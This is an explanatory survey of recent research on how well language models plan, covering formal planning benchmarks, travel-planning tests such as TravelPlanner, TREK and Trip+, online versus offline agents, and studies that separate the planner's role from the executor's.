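Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on obfuscated domains does not seem to depend mainly on recognizing the original puzzle. Its reasoning is partly visible, and Corrêa and his coauthors found that it often identified a domain from its structure, for instance by working out that a grid with pushable objects must be Sokoban. It did this consistently for Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never for Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. If its success depended mainly on recognition, obfuscation should have hurt it more in the second group. But it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognized and from 141 to 134 in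 those it did not.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning for obfuscated tasks, which lack familiar names, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Misleading names can reduce success more than random strings do. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) used such names to cut the Blocksworld success of two 2025 reasoning models from about 90% to between 33% and 40%. A model that misleading names can confuse may still plan very well in ordinary use, where names usually help.

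### Are the plans efficient?

The competition test accepted any valid plan, however long. Corrêa and his coauthors think classical planners still have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest one. But in April 2026, Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro matched the theoretical optimum with near-perfect precision on problems where classical planners failed altogether.

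In most of their problems, no tower contains more than one goal block, meaning a block that the goal mentions, so the simple procedure of clearing the goal blocks and then stacking them gives the shortest plan. Bohnet and colleagues could therefore calculate its length directly:

C = Σ 2 · depth(b) + 2 · (g − 1)

g is the number of goal blocks, depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b, and the sum runs over all goal blocks. The first term is the number of actions needed to clear the goal blocks, and the second is the number needed to stack them.

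The smallest problem in one of the test sets has 50 blocks in six towers, and its goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3, and three cover block 16. Moving each of these ten blocks out of the way takes two actions, and so does moving block 3 onto block 16, for a total of 22. No shorter plan exists, because all eleven blocks have to move. Gemini 3 Pro and LAMA both found 22-action plans.

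The problem description lists facts such as "b34 is on b3" in random order, so a planner has to work out which blocks are on which to reconstruct the towers. A fourth, harder set of problems puts two goal blocks in each tower and makes the planner alternate between towers, so dealing with one tower at a time no longer gives the shortest plan. The next table gives solution counts based on the paper's detailed results.

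| Problem set | Problems | Gemini 3 Pro, valid | Gemini 3 Pro, optimal | LAMA, valid | LAMA, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height, width and number of goal blocks all grow | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| One goal block, ever taller towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Ever more goal blocks, one per tower | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Ever more goal blocks, two per tower | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Gemini 3 Pro solved 43 of the 124 problems in the first three sets, and 38 of those 43 plans were optimal. "Near-perfect" is therefore a fair description of its valid plans, but not of how often it succeeded. In the standard set with many goal blocks, it solved 14 of 43 problems, and 9 of those 14 plans (64%) were optimal. The paper's figure of 21% for optimal solutions in this set is a share of all 43 problems, including the 29 that Gemini did not solve.

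With two goal blocks per tower, Gemini solved only 10% of the problems optimally, and the optimal share of its valid plans dropped to 28%. Most of its other valid plans were a quarter to a third longer than necessary. The paper's text gives an overall success rate of about 58% for both sets with many goal blocks, but the detailed results show 14 of 43 (33%) and 18 of 50 (36%). The optimality figures match the detailed results. By either count, Gemini solved the two sets about equally often, but its plans were much less efficient when the simple routine was no longer the best one.

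LAMA did better on this last set than the paper's summary suggests. It found as many optimal plans as Gemini. With eight towers, LAMA's plan took 84 actions, the minimum, while Gemini's took 110. Gemini did better from twelve towers onward and solved eight problems beyond the size at which LAMA stopped.

The classical planners also had only 60 seconds per problem, compared with 30 minutes in the competition test. A\* solved just one of the 174 problems, the smallest with a single goal block. It guarantees the shortest plan if it finishes, so it has to rule out every shorter plan, and it can't use the fact that the towers can be handled separately. In the 50-block example, the ten covering blocks alone can come off in 120 different orders, all equally good, and each block could also go on top of another tower instead of the table. Gemini succeeded by finding the simple procedure and carrying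 it out over hundreds of actions.

The length of Gemini's reasoning supports this account. When Gemini succeeded, it used about 47 reasoning tokens for each action in the shortest possible plan, however long that plan was. A planner that explored many alternatives would have to do more work per action as problems grew. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model works through the towers one after another and uses its written reasoning as memory. They leave open whether it also has an internal spatial map of the towers, which would help explain how it finds the right facts in a scrambled list so quickly.

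Gemini failed in two ways. On the largest problems, it sometimes wrote plans that did not resemble a solution, such as one with 16 actions for a problem that needed 1,614. In the set where everything grows, five of its 17 failed plans were exactly the right length, which suggests a mistake in an otherwise correct procedure.

Bohnet and colleagues also restated the problems as abstract puzzles about networks, without mentioning blocks, towers or tables. Gemini's success rate hardly changed in the sets with one goal block per tower, although it did not always solve the same problems. Of the 33 problems in the set where everything grows, it solved 16 in the Blocksworld version, 14 in the network version, and 22 in at least one of the two. Bohnet and colleagues suspect that the two versions lead the model to reason in partly different ways. Chance could produce the same pattern, since a model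 that sometimes makes mistakes will make them on different problems each time. Either way, the success rate on a single attempt understates how many problems someone could solve using the model with two attempts and a verifier.

### Judging what is reachable

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* that planning involves at least two abilities, which could help explain why Gemini can produce long, efficient plans while o1-preview fails to notice contradictory goals. They analyzed how language models answered 1,040 questions about planning problems in 13 domains. Some questions concern single steps, such as what the state will be after an action or whether a given plan works. Others concern everything that could happen, such as whether a fact can ever become true. A third group asks for *landmarks*, facts that must hold at some point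 in every valid plan. For example, if block A is under another block and has to move, "A is clear" is a landmark.

Huang and colleagues borrowed their method from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − b). Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The version that fitted best has two abilities and multiplies the chances:

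P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Because the two probabilities multiply, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 95% chance of handling the steps correctly and a 20% chance of correctly judging what is reachable answers 19% of such questions correctly. Perfecting the first ability would raise this only to 20%. The evidence for a second ability is real but limited, as the two-ability version correctly predicted 86.1% of unseen answers, compared with 84.7% for the one-ability version.

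The first ability, which Huang and colleagues call operational reasoning, improved with larger models and with step-by-step reasoning. The second, structural enumeration, barely changed. Giving the models files to record visited states and dead ends didn't help either. The next table shows results for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba. In the middle column, the prompt also supplied a complete and correct list of what was reachable. In the last column, the model had to write a program to produce that list.

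| Question | Reasoning alone | Complete list supplied | Model writes a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this plan work? | 93% | 95% | 55% |
| What is true after this action? | 76% | 75% | 13% |
| Which actions are possible now? | 39% | 44% | 28% |
| Which facts are reachable? | 57% | 70% | 35% |
| What are the landmarks? | 54% | 52% | 22% |
| Which actions can ever become possible? | 7% | 10% | 8% |

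The supplied list helped substantially with reachable facts. A list with errors made the answers worse, so the model was using the list's content. The programs usually failed because they described the problem wrongly. Whenever the model's own program produced a correct list, the final answer was correct too.

The list did not help with landmarks, though, and helped very little with the last question, so difficulty in producing the list cannot be the whole explanation. The two abilities are also less clearly divided than their names suggest. The model did worse at identifying which actions are possible now than at identifying reachable facts, even though the first task seems to involve only a single step. The hardest questions all seem to require the model to search for an answer or make sure that nothing is missing. When Huang and colleagues turned the hardest question into a yes-or-no question,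 accuracy across the models rose from about 3% to about 60%, although guessing would get half of the answers right.

Planning requires finding only one route that works, whereas showing that a goal is impossible requires ruling out every route. A model could therefore be poor at recognizing impossible goals and still write excellent plans, which limits how far this weakness supports the ceiling argument. The weakness should matter more where mistakes are irreversible, because avoiding a dead end requires knowing what a move will make unreachable. This may be one reason the models do much worse in Sokoban than in Spanner.

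Huang and colleagues tested only open models with at most 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), whereas DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. They did not test leading commercial models such as GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, and they acknowledge that larger models might behave differently.

Newer models still have trouble with some questions about a system's possible states. *PetriBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6 on reasoning about systems that move from state to state. In one set of questions, several weaker models scored about 50%, the score expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. Opus 5, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 94% on the easy items in that set and 54.5% on the hard ones, while the best version of GPT-5.6 fell from 94.5% to 69%. In another set, where guessing would score close to zero, Opus 5 fell only from 95.5% to 72%.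 These scores do not measure Huang's two abilities separately, but more reasoning did not reliably help here either. Opus 5 did better on the hard items at its second-highest setting, scoring 60% in the first set and 82% in the second.

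## Do the gains hold for tasks stated in ordinary language?

Formal tests give a model every action, rule and goal, but people who want something planned rarely do. They mention a destination and a budget, leave out what seems obvious, and expect the planner to look up the rest. Researchers often use travel to test this kind of planning, because most people can plan a trip and a program can check much of the result. Reasoning models have improved on these tests too, but less than on the formal ones, and some of their remaining failures have little to do with planning.

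### Thirteen constraints at once

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 travel requests and a database of almost four million records, nearly all of them flights. One of the easy requests, quoted in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), is for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach in March 2022 on a budget of $1,400. Harder requests involve up to eight people, and the longest trips last seven days and cover three cities. Graduate students wrote a valid plan for every request, taking about 12 minutes per plan. Xie and colleagues then reset the budgets using the cost of these plans, which left fewer ways to stay within budget.

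A plan has to satisfy up to 13 constraints. Five cover requests the traveler may make about budget, room type, house rules such as "no pets", cuisine and transportation. The other eight are "commonsense" constraints that the traveler does not state. For example, the plan must not repeat a restaurant, violate a hotel's minimum stay, or include made-up hotels or flights.

The test has two modes. In the two-stage mode, the model searches the database with tools and then writes a plan. In the planning-only mode, it receives the cities and all the information it needs. The *final pass rate* is the share of requests for which the plan satisfies every constraint.

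In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo passed 0.6% of the 1,000 test requests in the two-stage mode and 4.4% in the planning-only mode. *CRAFT*, a route-planning paper from November 2026, still cites the lower figure as evidence that language models are unreliable as direct planners. But that figure is for a 2023 model, and the all-or-nothing scoring makes the model's plans look worse than they were.

In the planning-only mode, GPT-4 Turbo satisfied 80.6% of the eight commonsense constraints. If each had held independently with that probability, all eight would have held in 0.806⁸, or about 18%, of the plans, compared with the actual 15.2%. The plans met all of the traveler's own demands 23.1% of the time. If that were independent of meeting the commonsense constraints, 3.5% of plans would have done both, which is close to the 4.4% that passed. The next table shows the same calculation for the easy requests,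 where the only demand is the budget.

| Constraint, easy requests | Two-stage | Planning only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing invented | 37.4% | 76.4% |
| Nothing essential missing | 53.4% | 94.5% |
| Activities in the right city | 69.3% | 89.1% |
| Reasonable route between cities | 44.5% | 99.4% |
| No repeated restaurant | 85.1% | 91.1% |
| No repeated attraction | 94.3% | 100% |
| No conflicting transportation | 70.1% | 60.1% |
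| Minimum stay respected | 46.8% | 37.4% |
| Within budget | 10.1% | 37.4% |
| All nine, if independent | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| All nine, actual | 1.1% | 8.0% |

The actual pass rates are higher than the products because failures tend to occur together in the same bad plans.

Most of the difference between the modes comes from gathering information. On seven-day trips, GPT-4 Turbo noted the results of fewer than one flight search on average, while the reference plans needed four. It then left out details or made them up. Some agents kept searching on the wrong dates, found nothing because the database covers only 2022, and eventually stopped.

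The budget and minimum-stay requirements were hard to meet even with all the information provided. Both depend on the whole itinerary, so a model that chooses one item at a time can break them without detecting it. A simple program that searched for the cheapest options met all the traveler's demands more often than GPT-4 Turbo (31.8%), although it never produced a fully valid plan.

### What raised the scores

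Later systems have done far better, but they received very different amounts of help.

| System | Help | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Search tools only | 0.6% |
| o3 | Search tools only | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 | Search tools only | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Search tools only | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | Search tools, training on 180 requests | 56.9% |
| Language model with a solver | A program finds the plan | 93.9% or 97.0% |
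| Gemini 1.5 with evolutionary search | A program scores each draft | 99.9% |

*Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores for o3, GPT-5 and the two Qwen3 entries. GPT-5's 21.2% is the best result here for a model without special training or an outside checker. OpenAI has released several stronger models since that test, so the score probably understates what an unaided model can do now.

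Zhu and colleagues trained Alibaba's open Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on TravelPlanner's own scoring rules. The most detailed version of the reward gave a plan partial credit for each constraint it satisfied. The 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.6% to 56.9%, and the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from zero to 56.4%.

Part of this gain came from learning the test's unstated rules. GPT-5 met all of the traveler's demands in 71.1% of its plans, but met all of the commonsense constraints, which the request left out, in only 23.4%. At an earlier stage of training, when its final pass rate was 47%, the larger Qwen3 model met all of the demands in 55.1% of its plans and all of the commonsense constraints in 78.5%. It had learned those constraints from its rewards, whereas GPT-5 had to guess them. On trip-planning problems from a different test,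 the larger model improved only from 11.3% to 19.5%, so most of what it had learned did not carry over.

Zhu and colleagues also found mistakes in GPT-5's plans that better guessing would not have prevented, including invented hotels, stays shorter than the required minimum, and trips that never returned to the starting city.

In systems with a solver, the language model translates the request into formal constraints, and a separate program searches for a plan that satisfies them. Zhu and colleagues report 93.9% for one such system, and Lee and colleagues report 97.0% for one that used GPT-4 as the translator. GPT-4 could therefore often translate a request correctly even when it could not plan for it. But a solver can enforce only the constraints it receives, so someone has to supply the commonsense ones.

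A program can also rule out many options before the model makes any choices. In *State-Centric Decision Process*, Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026) had a model plan a trip piece by piece, choosing each piece from options that already met the constraints. A small Gemini 3.1 model produced passing plans for 61.7% of the requests this way, compared with 7.2% when it had to gather information and plan in the usual way. The improvement resembles the gain from outside critics, which raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the same test to 20.6%.

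Even a perfect score would not show that a system can handle every part of real travel planning. *CRAFT* points out that these tests take travel times from a table, so a system can pass without working out a route.

### Needs that the traveler does not state

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test with 800 requests and an artificial database of flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars in 375 cities. A program does all the scoring. Of the requests, 533 have a solution, and each of these comes with a plan that passes every check, so a failure on one of them cannot mean that the task was impossible. The table shows the results for five of the 15 models tested.

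| Model | Fully correct plan | Met all needs | Invented nothing | Could be carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 46.2% | 50.7% | 94.9% | 86.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17.1% | 32.8% | 92.9% | 44.8% |
| GLM-5 | 13.1% | 31.3% | 90.1% | 41.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 19.9% | 81.6% | 40.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.9% | 30.2% | 94.6% | 14.1% |

The median model produced a fully correct plan for only 6.6% of the solvable requests. GPT-5.6 was the only leading closed model in the test. Qi and colleagues could not include Anthropic's Claude models because they were unavailable in the researchers' region.

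A plan can be carried out if the traveler visits attractions during opening hours and has enough time to get from one place to the next. The models had a tool that calculated travel times exactly as the scoring program did. GPT-5.6 still scheduled at least one impossible journey in 13.3% of the relevant tasks, and the worst model did so in 93.8%. These are planning failures, because the models could look up the travel times but did not make schedules that allowed for them.

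GPT-5.6 did much worse on needs that the traveler had not stated. Most requests describe the traveler as belonging to one or more of 13 types, such as people with children, elderly people or disabled people. TREK links each type to a list of suitable facilities, and the scoring program checks whether the bookings in each city include one of them. GPT-5.6 failed this check in 53.7% of the tasks where it applied.

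That one check accounts for most of GPT-5.6's low score. About 15% of the requests mention no traveler type, so roughly 54% of the model's plans must have avoided or passed the check. Since 46.2% of all its plans were fully correct, about 85% of the plans that avoided or passed the check also passed everything else. If the remaining plans were otherwise just as good, GPT-5.6 would have scored around 85% without this check. This is a rough estimate, because those remaining plans may have been worse.

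The check also requires the model to guess a family's needs from a short description, whereas a human travel agent could ask. A reasonable choice counts as a failure if it is not on the researchers' list.

### Requests that change

*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on planning trips in China when the traveler's requests or circumstances change during the conversation. The test has 153 conversations with 570 traveler messages. A new message might add a person, lower the budget or report that an attraction has closed. The model has to decide whether to write a plan, ask a question or explain that no plan exists, while remembering earlier requests that still apply.

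Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had solved more of the formal competition tasks than any classical planner, also wrote the best plans in this test. On a scale from 0 to 1, its plans scored 0.88 for feasibility and 0.90 for meeting explicit demands, but 0.64 for meeting preferences implied by the traveler's profile. It handled dates, hotels and budgets reliably but did less well at choosing restaurants, attractions and transportation.

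Revising a plan was harder than writing one. When the weather changed or an attraction closed, Gemini chose the right kind of response about 90% of the time, but its score for making the requested changes fell to 0.60. In the longest conversations, where requirements accumulated, that score dropped to 0.41 after an ambiguous message.

The Trip+ results on comfort call for more caution. Chen and colleagues found problems with pace, such as crowded days or too little rest, in 99% of Gemini's valid plans. The rate may be that high partly because the rule is strict. They also had four language models rate how tiring the trip would be from the traveler's point of view, but they acknowledge that such ratings cannot capture real fatigue.

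### Poor search or poor understanding?

The travel failures have several causes, and not all of these causes support the ceiling argument, which depends on language models being weak at finding sequences of actions that reach a goal.

Some failures involve search or bookkeeping, such as GPT-4 Turbo's over-budget plans and the impossible journeys in TREK. Stronger models have far fewer of these. Other failures occur because the request doesn't state everything a successful plan needs. GPT-5 met the stated demands in TravelPlanner three times as often as the unstated ones, and unstated needs were by far GPT-5.6's largest problem in TREK. A precise goal would prevent much of this second kind of failure.

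Omissions are harder to classify. In *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of planning for several people with different wishes, the most common error by far was leaving out transportation within a city. Adding a taxi ride takes hardly any search, but the model first has to detect that the plan needs one, and detecting such gaps is part of planning.

Low scores for unstated preferences are weak evidence of a limit on what a plan can achieve, because a hotel without a playground may disappoint a family, but the trip can still go ahead. Failures to anticipate practical obstacles are stronger evidence, since a plan that relies on a closed road fails whether or not anyone mentioned the road. TREK's test of whether a plan can be carried out is closer to a test for such obstacles, and GPT-5.6 scored 86.3% on it.

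### Ordinary language with exact rules

Travel tests combine everyday language with unstated needs, so it is hard to tell which of the two makes them difficult. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues separated the two in October 2026. They described 50 planning tasks in plain English, including every rule, and checked the answers against a PDDL version hidden from the models. Three of the five domains are standard: Blocksworld, Logistics and Gripper (in which a robot carries balls between rooms). The two new domains involve assigning work to computer servers and placing hospital patients in suitable beds.

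Forty of the 50 tasks have a solution. The researchers tried six prompting methods offline, where the model writes its whole plan in advance, and three agent designs online, where it acts step by step. The table gives the share of the 40 solvable tasks that each model solved.

| Model | Offline, simple prompt | Offline, best prompt | Online, best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
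| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |

GPT-4o did best when it reasoned step by step before writing its plan, succeeding on 77.5% of the 40 tasks. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 65% to 90%, and none of the differences between prompting methods remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The most elaborate method, which explored several partial plans at once, used about 22 times as many tokens as a simple prompt and usually did worse.

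These results suggest that stating a task in plain English is not much of an obstacle when the description includes all the rules. They do not prove it, because the models did not attempt the same tasks in PDDL.

### Why acting step by step need not be harder

Every model did worse online than offline. This is surprising, because Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that an online agent can always do at least as well as an offline planner built on the same model. The proof describes an agent that works as follows:

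1. It uses its first few calls to read the full description of the task.
2. It gives this description to the offline planner and receives a complete plan.
3. It carries out the plan one action at a time, without looking at anything else.
4. It announces that it has finished. If the planner found the task impossible, the agent says so instead of acting.

The simulated world starts in the state that the planner assumed, and each action has only its stated effects. A valid offline plan therefore also succeeds online, because the agent can take every action in it and ends in the same final state.

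The agent also needs enough calls. In these experiments it needed four to read the task, one for each action and one to finish. A task with a shortest plan of ten actions therefore takes at least 15 calls, and the limit was 30. An agent could check the state before every action and still finish in 25. Every plan that had succeeded offline would have fit within the limit.

The proof shows that such an agent exists, but a language model may not behave like one. Only 7.3% of the models' actions came directly after a check of the current state, and in 58% of the attempts that included any action, the models never checked it at all. About two-thirds of the attempts at solvable tasks ended when the model tried an impossible action.

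A lack of checking alone cannot explain why the models did worse online, since an offline planner cannot check anything either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think a more likely cause is that the agents committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan. In one agent design, a second call to the same model reviewed each action before the agent took it. This did not help, because the reviewer had only the information the agent already had, and its objections often used up the remaining calls.

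### Impossible tasks

The models were also poor at recognizing when a task had no solution. The impossible tasks included building a circular tower of blocks and making deliveries in a city with no truck. Across all models and methods, only 32 of 360 impossible cases (8.9%) were recognized. More than half of the correct offline answers were for a single task, in which the robot could never pick up a ball. The models made the opposite mistake, declaring a solvable task impossible, only once in 1,440 attempts.

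In TREK, by contrast, GPT-5.6 correctly refused 97% of the 267 impossible requests and gave the right reason. In a third of the requests, the traveler asked for a particular hotel, attraction or type of car that did not exist, and in another third, no flight served a required route. A database search could reveal either problem. In the remaining 89, the budget was too small for any valid trip, which is harder to establish. GPT-5.6 made only eight mistakes in total, so it handled at least 81 of these 89 correctly. This is real progress, but it does not show that GPT-5.6 could rule out every way to reach a goal in a task with more complicated rules.

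### How old are the tested models?

The four models in the October 2026 study were already old when it appeared. The versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from the summer of 2024, and the Gemini 2.0 models from around the beginning of 2025. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models without built-in reasoning because the prompting methods they wanted to test were designed for such models, and they note that reasoning models may behave differently.

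Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about twelve times as many of the formal competition tasks as GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o. We therefore cannot use the 40% online score to estimate how current models would perform.

Newer models still make mistakes on everyday tasks. In *MobilePA-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants that plan and carry out tasks on a phone, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score at 76.9%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 75.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.2%. GPT-6 Astra scored 93.3% on using predefined skills but 53.9% on working with other agents. These scores combine planning with tool use, memory and coordination, so they do not measure the quality of the plans alone.

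## How much of an agent's success comes from the plan, and how much from carrying it out?

An agent can fail a task because its plan was bad or because it carried out a good plan badly. Most agent tests record only the final result, so their scores combine planning and execution. The ceiling argument concerns only the optimization in the plan, so it requires measuring planning separately.

Many agent systems use one language model as the planner and another as the executor, which carries out the plan with tools such as an email program. Researchers can replace one model and keep the other. If a weaker planner lowers the success rate more than a weaker executor does, success on the tested tasks depends more on the plan than on its execution.

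### Swapping planners and executors

In *PEAR*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on 84 simulated tasks in banking, travel booking, workplace chat, and email and calendars. One task is to look up a Paris hotel and book it if its rating is above 4. The planner can inspect the simulated accounts but cannot change anything. It writes a list of steps, each naming a tool and its exact inputs, and the executor must follow the list in order without relying on its own knowledge. The planner can then look at the results and write further steps.

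With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the planner, the system completed 30% to 34% of the tasks. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the executor and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner, it completed 49%. Dong and colleagues conclude that a weak planner does far more damage than a weak executor. But those pairs differ in more than one way, since none combined a Gemini 2.0 Flash planner with a Gemini 2.5 Pro executor. The next table includes only pairs made from the same two models.

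| Stronger and weaker model | Stronger in both roles | Weaker executor | Weaker planner | Weaker in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | 70% | 72% | 49% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64% | 41% | 34% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 75% | 78% | 76% |

The GPT results clearly support the conclusion that planning matters more. Using GPT-5 nano as the planner lowered the system's score by 21 points, while using it as the executor did not lower the score at all. For the Gemini models, the weaker planner lowered the score by 31 points and the weaker executor by 24, a small difference when each score is uncertain by three to five points. Swapping the DeepSeek models made little difference in either role. Each swap measures only how much two particular models differ in a role, so these results do not establish that planning matters more in general.

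Part of the planner's value in this system also comes from taking account of earlier results, beyond writing an opening plan. In another experiment, Dong and colleagues removed the record of what had happened earlier in the task. With GPT-5 as the planner and GPT-5 mini as the executor, the success rate was 87% when only the planner had the record and 70% when neither did. Giving the executor the record too brought no further gain.

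### Do agents follow their own plans?

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, September 2026) seems to point the other way. The researchers asked agents to write a plan and then checked whether they followed it. The tests included ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as finding a bar of soap and putting it in a cabinet, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source software.

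An agent usually gets its plan in its prompt and then chooses one action at a time. On ALFWorld, SWE-bench Verified and a web-browsing test, agents working this way carried out all the planned steps in order in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the test. They were less likely to follow longer plans. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed 37% of its plans with four or five steps, 21% of those with six or seven, and none of the longer ones. These figures are rough because two people who judged a sample of the runs agreed with each other only weakly.

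Oota and colleagues then wrote a separate control program for each of four kinds of plan, so that the program rather than the model enforced the plan's structure. The table shows the success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| How the agent works | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No plan, one action at a time | 44% | 38% |
| Plan in the prompt, one action at a time | 48% | 36% |
| Program enforces a fixed plan | 56% | 37% |
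| Program has the model revise the plan after each step | 63% | 40% |
| Program splits the task into subgoals for separate workers | 84% | 44% |
| Program carries out several plans and picks the best run | 92% | 40% |
| Model chooses one of these four programs | 72% | 42% |

Better execution explains only part of the study's headline result, a rise from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, although Oota and colleagues attribute the rise to it. The 92% comes from an agent that carries out several plans from the same starting point and keeps the best result. This is easy in a simulation that can be reset, but most real plans can be tried only once. With a single run, the best result on ALFWorld was 84%. The programs also prompt the model to write different plans. On ALFWorld, the plans divided into subgoals had about 13 steps, while the ones the model revised as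 it went had about four. When the model chose the kind of plan itself, as it had to in the usual setup, the gains were smaller, from 48% to 72% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 42% on SWE-bench Verified.

The study also had a language model grade the plans from 0 to 3. Plans in the usual setup scored 2.84 and led to success 48% of the time, while plans divided into subgoals scored 2.72 and succeeded about 85% of the time. Across individual tasks, the grades barely predicted success. This is weak evidence about how much the quality of a plan matters, because most of the grades were close to the maximum and a grader that has never seen the house cannot tell whether the soap is in the bathroom.

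### Why the two studies can both be right

Success usually requires both a workable plan and competent execution. If a planner writes a workable plan 90% of the time and an executor carries out workable plans successfully 50% of the time, together they succeed 45% of the time. A perfect planner would raise this only to 50%, while an executor with a 95% success rate would raise it to about 86%. If the planner's and executor's original rates were swapped, improving the planner would help more. Each study could therefore have found the weaker part of its own system.

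The systems also divide decisions differently between planner and executor. In PEAR, the plan names every tool and input, so the executor has little left to decide. On ALFWorld, the planner does not know where most objects are, so the executor has to respond to what it finds. The experiments differ too, because Dong and colleagues replaced the model, whereas Oota and colleagues kept the model and replaced the program that controlled it.

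A cleaner experiment gives the same written plans to two executors. *Plan-and-Patch* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this on ALFWorld and on TextCraft, a test in which the agent makes items by combining ingredients. Two small models, each with 8 billion parameters, wrote the plans. One was an ordinary language model and the other a diffusion model, which fills in many words at once instead of writing from left to right.

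| Test | Author of the plans | Executed by Qwen3-8B | Executed by Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Diffusion model | 44% | 96% |
| ALFWorld | Ordinary language model | 46% | 95% |
| TextCraft | Diffusion model | 63% | 94% |
| TextCraft | Ordinary language model | 66% | 94% |

With the same plans, a stronger executor more than doubled the success rate on ALFWorld. Kumar and colleagues could identify the failed step in 106 of Qwen3-8B's failed runs. In 103 of those, the same step appeared in a reference plan based on an expert's demonstration.

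But the experiment did not test Claude Sonnet 5 without a plan, so we can't tell how much the plans helped it. Qwen3-8B completed 38% of the ALFWorld tasks without a plan, and plans raised that by only six to eight percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 might have done nearly as well alone. If so, most of the steering came from the executor, and we could learn very little from testing the 8-billion-parameter planner about what its plans could achieve with a more capable executor.

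### Does the format matter?

Kumar and colleagues also changed the plans' format from computer-readable tags marking each step to headings and numbered sentences. They retrained the planners but kept the tasks the same. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B's success rose from 44% to 62% with the diffusion model's plans and from 46% to 68% with the other model's. Claude Sonnet 5 did equally well with both formats. A clear format seems to help mainly executors that have trouble following instructions.

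Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, compared four plan formats on tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites. They kept only the 158 tasks that five models had failed in all 25 attempts without a separate planner. A planner received the goal and the first web page and wrote a numbered list, a checklist, a short narrative or something like computer code. An executor had up to 30 actions to carry out the plan, and each combination of planner, executor and format had five attempts at every task.

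No format was always best. In the best combination, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the plan as a numbered list and Gemini 2.5 Flash carried it out. This combination solved 10.7% of the tasks at least once, and about half of its attempts at those tasks succeeded. The table averages the paper's results to compare the three choices.

| What varies | Tasks solved at least once, on average |
|---|---|
| Executor | Qwen2.5-VL 4.5%, GPT-4.1 mini 5.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 7.9% |
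| Planner | Qwen2.5-VL 5.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 5.5%, GPT-4.1 mini 6.5% |
| Format | Code 5.1%, list 6.0%, checklist 6.0%, narrative 6.3% |

The choice of executor made the most difference here, the opposite of what Dong and colleagues found. But all the differences are small, just a few tasks out of 158.

Zambrano and colleagues argue that any success on these tasks must be due to planning, because agents without a plan had never solved them. Luck could also explain a success, since the planning agents together had 195 attempts at each task. If an agent had a 1% chance of solving a task with or without a plan, it would fail 25 attempts in a row 78% of the time, but 195 further attempts would produce at least one success 86% of the time.

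### Testing execution alone

The opposite approach is to supply the plan and test only whether a model can carry it out. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common words. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words were the plan and the dictionary was all the knowledge required, so the model only had to work out the next sum.

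Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in this experiment, fell below 50% accuracy on the total within 15 turns.

A simple formula describes how small error rates limit long tasks. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes t steps with probability pᵗ. The longest task it can complete with probability s has H steps, where pᴴ = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

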